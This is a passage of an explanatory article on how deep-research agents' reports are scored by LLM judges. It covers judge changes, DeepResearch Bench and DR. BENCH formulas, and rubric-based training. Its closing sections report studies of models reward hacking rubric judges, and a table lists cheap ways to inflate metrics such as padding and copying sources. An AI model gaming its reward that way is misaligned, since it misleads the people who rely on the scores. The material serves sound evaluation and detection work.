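A judge's selection also changes when the same version scores everything twice, and the third column accounts for this. The new Mistral judge still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed that its scores had become useless.

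These changes need different remedies. If the scores have shifted uniformly, the tester can adjust the scale. If the order has changed, the tester has to rescore the old reports or keep the old judge. If the scores no longer separate good work from bad, the new judge is unusable. Zhang and Yang propose diagnosing the change with about 200 calls to the models, using 48 proposals that include known good and flawed ones. However, they set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, and a small set can understate a change. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the pass/fail result changed for 12.5% of the 48 proposals but for 33% of a larger set.

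Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so using several adds little protection. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a majority vote of five runs of a small Qwen model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single run. In another of the paper's experiments, the program counted any unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A. Nobody recorded how often this happened, so its effect on the result is unknown.

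### A routine for validating a judge

Before using a judge:

1. Define the verdict so that a person and the judge can apply the same rule. For citations, specify what counts as one claim and whether partial support passes.
2. Draw about 200 claims from at least 50 reports, including reports from every system under test. If the real decision will be between systems of similar quality, the sample should contain such systems.
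3. Have two people with suitable expertise label each claim independently, with the same source text that the judge will receive and without seeing its verdict. Record how often they disagree before they settle on a final label.
4. Adjust the judge's instructions on half of the claims and measure its accuracy on the other half, keeping all the claims from one report in the same half. Otherwise the instructions may fit the labelled examples better than anything else.
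5. For each system, calculate the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that the judge accepts. Count unreadable replies separately.
6. Run the judge again on the same material, then with harmless padding added and, if it compares reports, with their order reversed. Plant some errors as well, as REFLECT does.
7. Publish the raw and corrected scores with their margins, the numbers of claims and reports, the rule for ties, and the disagreement between the human labellers.
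8. Save the claims, labels, source texts, instructions and exact model version.

When the judge or its instructions change, evaluators should run the new version on the saved claims before using it to score anything that matters. They should compare the change in scores with the variation between two runs of the old version, and check the order and spread of the scores as well as their average. If the order has changed, they should rescore the earlier reports before comparing them with new ones.

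When a tested system changes, the tester needs to label a new sample of claims from the new version's reports and recalculate the judge's error rates, because the saved claims contain only the old version's mistakes. A small sample will reveal only large changes. If the judge accepts nine of 30 unsupported claims, its estimated error rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 16 points, so the real rate could have risen from 30% to 45% without the tester noticing.

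## Combining the checks into a score

The separate checks give an evaluator several numbers for each report. Ranking systems or picking the best of several drafts requires a single score, so someone has to decide how far good writing can make up for weak evidence. Two sensible ways of combining the numbers can rank the same reports in opposite orders, even when every check is accurate.

### DeepResearch Bench

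*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026), a widely used leaderboard for deep-research agents, scores reports and their citations separately. Its 100 tasks cover 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. To match what people ask for, the researchers found 44,019 requests for deep research among 96,147 real queries and divided the tasks among fields in proportion to those requests. Experts in each field wrote the tasks.

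The quality score, called RACE, compares a report with a reference report on the same task:

1. An LLM judge decides how much weight four qualities deserve for this task: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability.
2. For each quality, the judge writes specific criteria and weights those too.
3. A language model removes all links, citation marks, footnotes and reference lists from the report.
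4. The judge reads the report alongside the reference and marks both from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
5. The weighted marks add up to a total for each of the two.

RACE score = 100 × report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total)

A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the reference averages 7 out of 10, a perfect report scores only 58.8. Improvements also count for less near the top, where going from 9 to 10 adds 2.6 points, compared with 4.5 for going from 5 to 6. The references came from Google's deep-research agent in April 2025, so a score above 50 means only that the judge rated a report above one from an old AI system.

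Readability affects the score directly. It has a weight of 15% in the paper's example, which is a question about investing in charging stations for electric cars. If the reference gets 7 for everything and a report matches it except for a 9 in readability, the report scores 51.0. That gain is small, but leading systems' scores often differ by less.

The RACE judge never sees a report's citations, so weak references can't lower the score directly, even if every one is invented. The judge could mark down a claim that it recognised as false, but it has no sources to check.

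A separate procedure called FACT covers the citations. A language model extracts each cited statement with its web address and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. It then reads the page and decides whether the page supports the statement. FACT produces two numbers:

citation accuracy = average over all tasks of (supported pairs ÷ all pairs)

effective citations = supported pairs in all reports ÷ number of tasks

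Citation accuracy is a form of citation precision. Claims without citations affect neither number, except that a report with no citations at all gets an accuracy of zero. These are some of the 2025 results:

| System | RACE | Readability | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 49.4 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 47.1 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
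| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 44.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 41.5 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 44.1 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 44.7 | 39.4% | 8.4 |

The last two systems have the same quality score, but one system's citations held up more than twice as often as the other's. The system with the weaker citations was also slightly more readable than Perplexity's deep-research agent.

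On 100 pairs that people also checked, the FACT judge agreed with 96% of their "supported" verdicts and 92% of their "not supported" verdicts. That is good agreement for such a check, though the sample is small.

### Agreement with experts, and the leaders

To test RACE, Du and colleagues recruited more than 70 people with master's degrees and relevant expertise. They scored reports by four agents on the 50 Chinese tasks, with three people per task. The researchers then counted how often each method preferred the same report of a pair as the experts did:

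| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A simple request for a score | 58.9% |
| RACE without the reference report | 66.6% |
| RACE with the same criteria for every task | 68.3% |
| RACE without weights | 71.1% |
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| Experts with each other | 68.4% |

The reference report helped noticeably, but the elaborate weights made almost no difference. The correlation between RACE's and the experts' average scores for each system was 0.995, but there were only four systems. On individual tasks, the correlation averaged 0.60, even after the researchers dropped 13 tasks on which the experts' scores were inconsistent.

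The experts spent about an hour and a half on each task's four reports, or about 22 minutes per report. The paper puts a thorough review at 30 to 60 minutes, so they probably didn't check many sources. Their agreement with RACE is therefore evidence about how reports read and what they contain, but hardly any about citations. The model-written criteria are another weakness. Li and colleagues, from the same laboratory, later warned that scores based on such criteria can be biased compared with experts' judgments and hard to verify.

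In May 2026 DeepResearch Bench changed its judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5, because Google was about to withdraw the older model. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, slightly more than Gemini 3.1 Pro (71.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (71.0%). The organisers put scores from the old and new judges on separate leaderboards and planned to stop accepting scores from the old judge after May.

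The last leaders that DeepResearch Bench announced under the old judge, in mid-April 2026, were Xiaoyi DeepResearch (57.00), Cellcog Max (56.67) and Grep Deep Research (56.23). First place had changed twice in four weeks. Assuming a system's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across tasks, the 95% margin of error on a 100-task average is about 1 point, which is more than the 0.77-point gap between first and third.

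In September, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Liu, 2026) gave a score of 55.25 for a newer system. That score can't simply be ranked against the April scores, because the official judge had changed in between. Developers also choose their comparisons. *DiffResearch* (2026) reports that its own system, at 48.03, beats OpenAI Deep Research (46.45) and Claude Research (45.00), but the April leaders had scored about nine points more.

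Published scores can leave out citation results. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) ran both RACE and FACT, but its main table gives only the RACE score. The leaderboard's announcements of new leaders also give a single overall score, so readers who choose a system by that score learn nothing about its citations.

### Averaging and multiplying

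Suppose an evaluator does include citations. Two invented reports have these scores:

| | Readability | Coverage | Insight | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report P | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Report S | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

P reads better and covers more, but the sources back only 40% of its citations. The winner depends on the rule:

| Rule | P | S | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all four | 0.725 | 0.713 | P |
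| Coverage × support | 0.32 | 0.55 | S |
| Support of at least 0.8 | fails | passes | S |

A plain average treats the qualities as interchangeable, so P's extra 0.25 for readability cancels more than half of its 0.45 deficit in support. Giving support slightly more weight is enough for S to win, for example 28% instead of 25%, with the other three qualities sharing the rest equally. Leaving support out, as RACE does, puts P ahead by 0.83 to 0.67. The weights therefore decide the result, and an evaluator can't tell from the reports which weights are right.

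Multiplying coverage by support gives a score that is easier to interpret. If citations hold equally often for all of a report's points, the product estimates the share of expected points that the report both makes and backs with a source. That estimate is about 32% for P and 55% for S. The product doesn't measure readability or insight, so the evaluator has to judge those separately.

Multiplication also needs scales with a true zero. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 5, the worst possible report still gets a fifth of the maximum. A RACE score of 50 doesn't mean half of anything, so multiplying it by citation accuracy would give a number that is hard to interpret. Every extra factor also lowers the result, so four scores of 0.8 multiply to 0.41, which looks like a failure although each part is good.

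### The formula in Dr. Bench

*DR. BENCH* (2025) shows how little citations can matter even in a formula that multiplies. It has 214 tasks in ten broad domains, each with a rubric, a list of trustworthy links and two lists of keywords, all chosen by experts. The score is:

score = 100 × quality × (1 − drift) × source factor

Quality is the average of two rubric scores, one for the specific task and one for reports in general. Drift measures departure from the topic. Missing keywords that a focused report should contain make up 70% of it, and the presence of words that suggest a digression makes up 30%. The source factor is:

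source factor = 1 + 0.2 × (0.7 × share of the trustworthy links cited + 0.3 × share of citations to the same websites)

The source factor can range from 1 to 1.2, so good sources can raise a score by up to 20% but bad ones can't lower it. A report with a quality of 0.6 and a drift of 0.5 scores 30 if it cites none of the expected sites, even if it invented all its citations. In practice the factor hardly varied:

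| Model (2025) | Quality | 1 − drift | Source factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen deep research | 0.635 | 0.525 | 1.029 | 34.6 |
| Perplexity Sonar deep research | 0.618 | 0.527 | 1.024 | 33.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.671 | 0.467 | 1.015 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 0.556 | 0.459 | 1.038 | 27.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 0.400 | 0.474 | 1.015 | 19.3 |

Across all 13 models, the highest source factor was only 3.6% above the lowest, while the highest quality score was 68% above the lowest. The general rubric includes citation quality, but matching a page's address to a list can't show whether the page supports the claim.

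The drift factor had more influence. Kimi K2 had the best quality score but finished fourth overall, mainly because of the keywords it used. Counting keywords is a crude way to measure focus. In a report on electric vehicles, "fuel cars" counts as a digression, even though the reader may need a comparison with them. A system could also improve its score by repeating the expected words.

### Minimum requirements

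Setting a minimum score for a check prevents high scores on other checks from making up for a low score on that one. If the minimum for support is 0.8, P fails however well it reads, and the evaluator compares only the reports that pass. This suits uses in which a wrong claim does more harm than dull writing or a missing detail.

The weakness of the method is that it turns a noisy measurement into a yes or no. S passes if the evaluator knows that its true support is 0.85, but the evaluator usually has only a sample of claims. The table assumes that the claims are independent and every verdict is right:

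| Claims checked | Chance of rejecting S (true support 0.85) | Chance of accepting a report with true support of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 41% |
| 50 | 12% | 26% |
| 100 | 7% | 15% |

An inaccurate judge makes this worse. If it passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones, S's expected score falls to 0.81, and a check of 20 claims would reject S about a third of the time.

The choice of threshold is also a judgement. With a minimum of 0.9, both reports fail, and with 0.4, both pass. With 0.8, reports scoring 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite results, although no sample of realistic size could distinguish them. A fixed threshold also counts a wrong date in the background section the same as a wrong dose in medical advice.

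The evaluator could solve part of the problem by rejecting reports that score below 0.7, accepting those above 0.9 and checking more claims in the rest. Strict requirements make more sense for faults that a person can confirm, such as a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

Developers already use such conditions in training. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, gives a fixed score of −0.5 to any response that is cut off before the end and applies its rubric only to complete responses. Software can check whether a response is complete, so this condition is much less noisy than a support threshold.

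### When a score becomes a target

A score that works well for measuring reports can work badly for selecting them. Suppose an agent writes ten equally good drafts and each draft's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 8 points above that draft's true value. The evaluator should therefore score the selected draft again, using claims that weren't used to select it.

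Random error at least has no direction. If the score systematically favours something cheap, selection will favour it too, and training will teach the system to produce it:

| Score used alone | Cheap way to raise it | A check that would show the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | Make few claims, or copy sentences from the sources | Coverage, and a comparison with the sources' wording |
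| Coverage | Write more and mention everything | Comparison at equal length, and precision |
| Number of supported citations | Add trivial facts that are easy to cite | Relevance, and the share of citations that hold |

FACT's count of effective citations illustrates the last row. Gemini's agent beat Perplexity's on it by 111 to 31. Dividing these counts by citation accuracy gives roughly 137 cited statements per report for Gemini and 35 for Perplexity, so a Gemini report would have contained about 25 unsupported citations and a Perplexity report three or four. Gemini's extra citations may have been useful, but they raise the count whether or not they were, and unsupported citations don't lower it.

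Combining measures makes shortcuts less effective. For example, padding that raises a report's coverage may lower its precision. But a system can still learn to exploit whatever the combined score doesn't measure.

### How DR Tulu's rubrics change

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. With a fixed rubric, the model has thousands of attempts to discover what the judge will accept. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, tried to prevent this by changing the rubric during training:

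1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question, and a language model writes criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the model being trained searches and writes several reports on the same question.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the reports and adds new criteria. Positive ones reward useful findings that the existing rubric doesn't mention, and negative ones penalise bad habits.
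4. GPT-4.1-mini scores each report on each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. The program deletes added criteria on which all the reports got the same score. It keeps a limited number of the rest, choosing those that separate the reports most.

A negative criterion can penalise bad habits, such as the paper's example of copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision. Separate rewards cover the format, the use of search and the quality of citations.

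The comparison in step 3 can reveal faults that nobody anticipated when writing the first rubric. The deletion in step 5 saves money, but if all the reports have the same serious fault, the program may remove the criterion for it because that criterion doesn't distinguish between them. The permanent criteria prevent this only if they cover the fault.

The resulting model has 8 billion parameters, which is small. It first learned from 16,000 examples that GPT-5 had produced, and then went through reinforcement learning. These are its scores before and after that second stage, with two other systems for comparison:

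| System | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu before reinforcement learning | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu after it | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |

The training raised scores on all four benchmarks by 6 to 16 points. But LLM judges assigned those scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what such judges rate highly.

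The comparison with Tongyi, another open model, shows how much a scoring rule can affect a result. DR Tulu scored 15.6 points higher on average, and about two thirds of this lead came from ScholarQA-CS2. Half of that benchmark's score depends on citations, and Tongyi's reports had none, so it could score at most 50. It scored 46.5. The penalty is reasonable for a research report, but the gap mostly reflects missing citations rather than worse answers.

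In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a successor on questions that an agent wrote from a collection of documents. The agent also used those documents to write the checks on the answers. The new model practised in a simulated search environment instead of on the live web. Such checks rest on known evidence, but they don't cover anything the agent left out.

### Documented cases of gaming

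Experiments in 2026 show that a model can raise its rubric score without improving its answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes. The training judge may accept an answer that doesn't satisfy the criterion, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

A stronger judge helps only with mistakes in applying the rubric. In one experiment, a model was trained on medical questions, with a strong judge scoring its answers against a rubric. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. LLM judges often judge quality poorly without a rubric, so this doesn't prove that the answers got worse overall. But the training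 evidently made them worse in some ways that the rubric ignored and the judges noticed.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect when a model is exploiting the judge that scores it during training. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both score the model's answers to questions of a kind it did not train on. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The researchers also record the share of criteria that the training judge counts as met but the stronger judge does not. They acknowledge that the stronger judge can be wrong too.

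The proposed remedy is to leave out some criteria at random at each step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. The two methods can complement each other, since leaving out criteria at random doesn't add any that the rubric is missing.

In ordinary training, several of a judge's biases may act at once, and nobody knows which of them the model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore built known biases into a judge. They could then see when a model began to exploit a bias, and test an agent that looks for that moment in the training logs.

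These experiments show why a developer who trains on a score needs another measure that stays out of training, though none of them shows that a leading product has gamed DeepResearch Bench. For research reports, a good choice is to have people regularly check a random sample of claims against the full sources. If coverage and the automatic support score rise but the results of that check don't improve, the developer should look for padding and copied sentences before releasing the new version.
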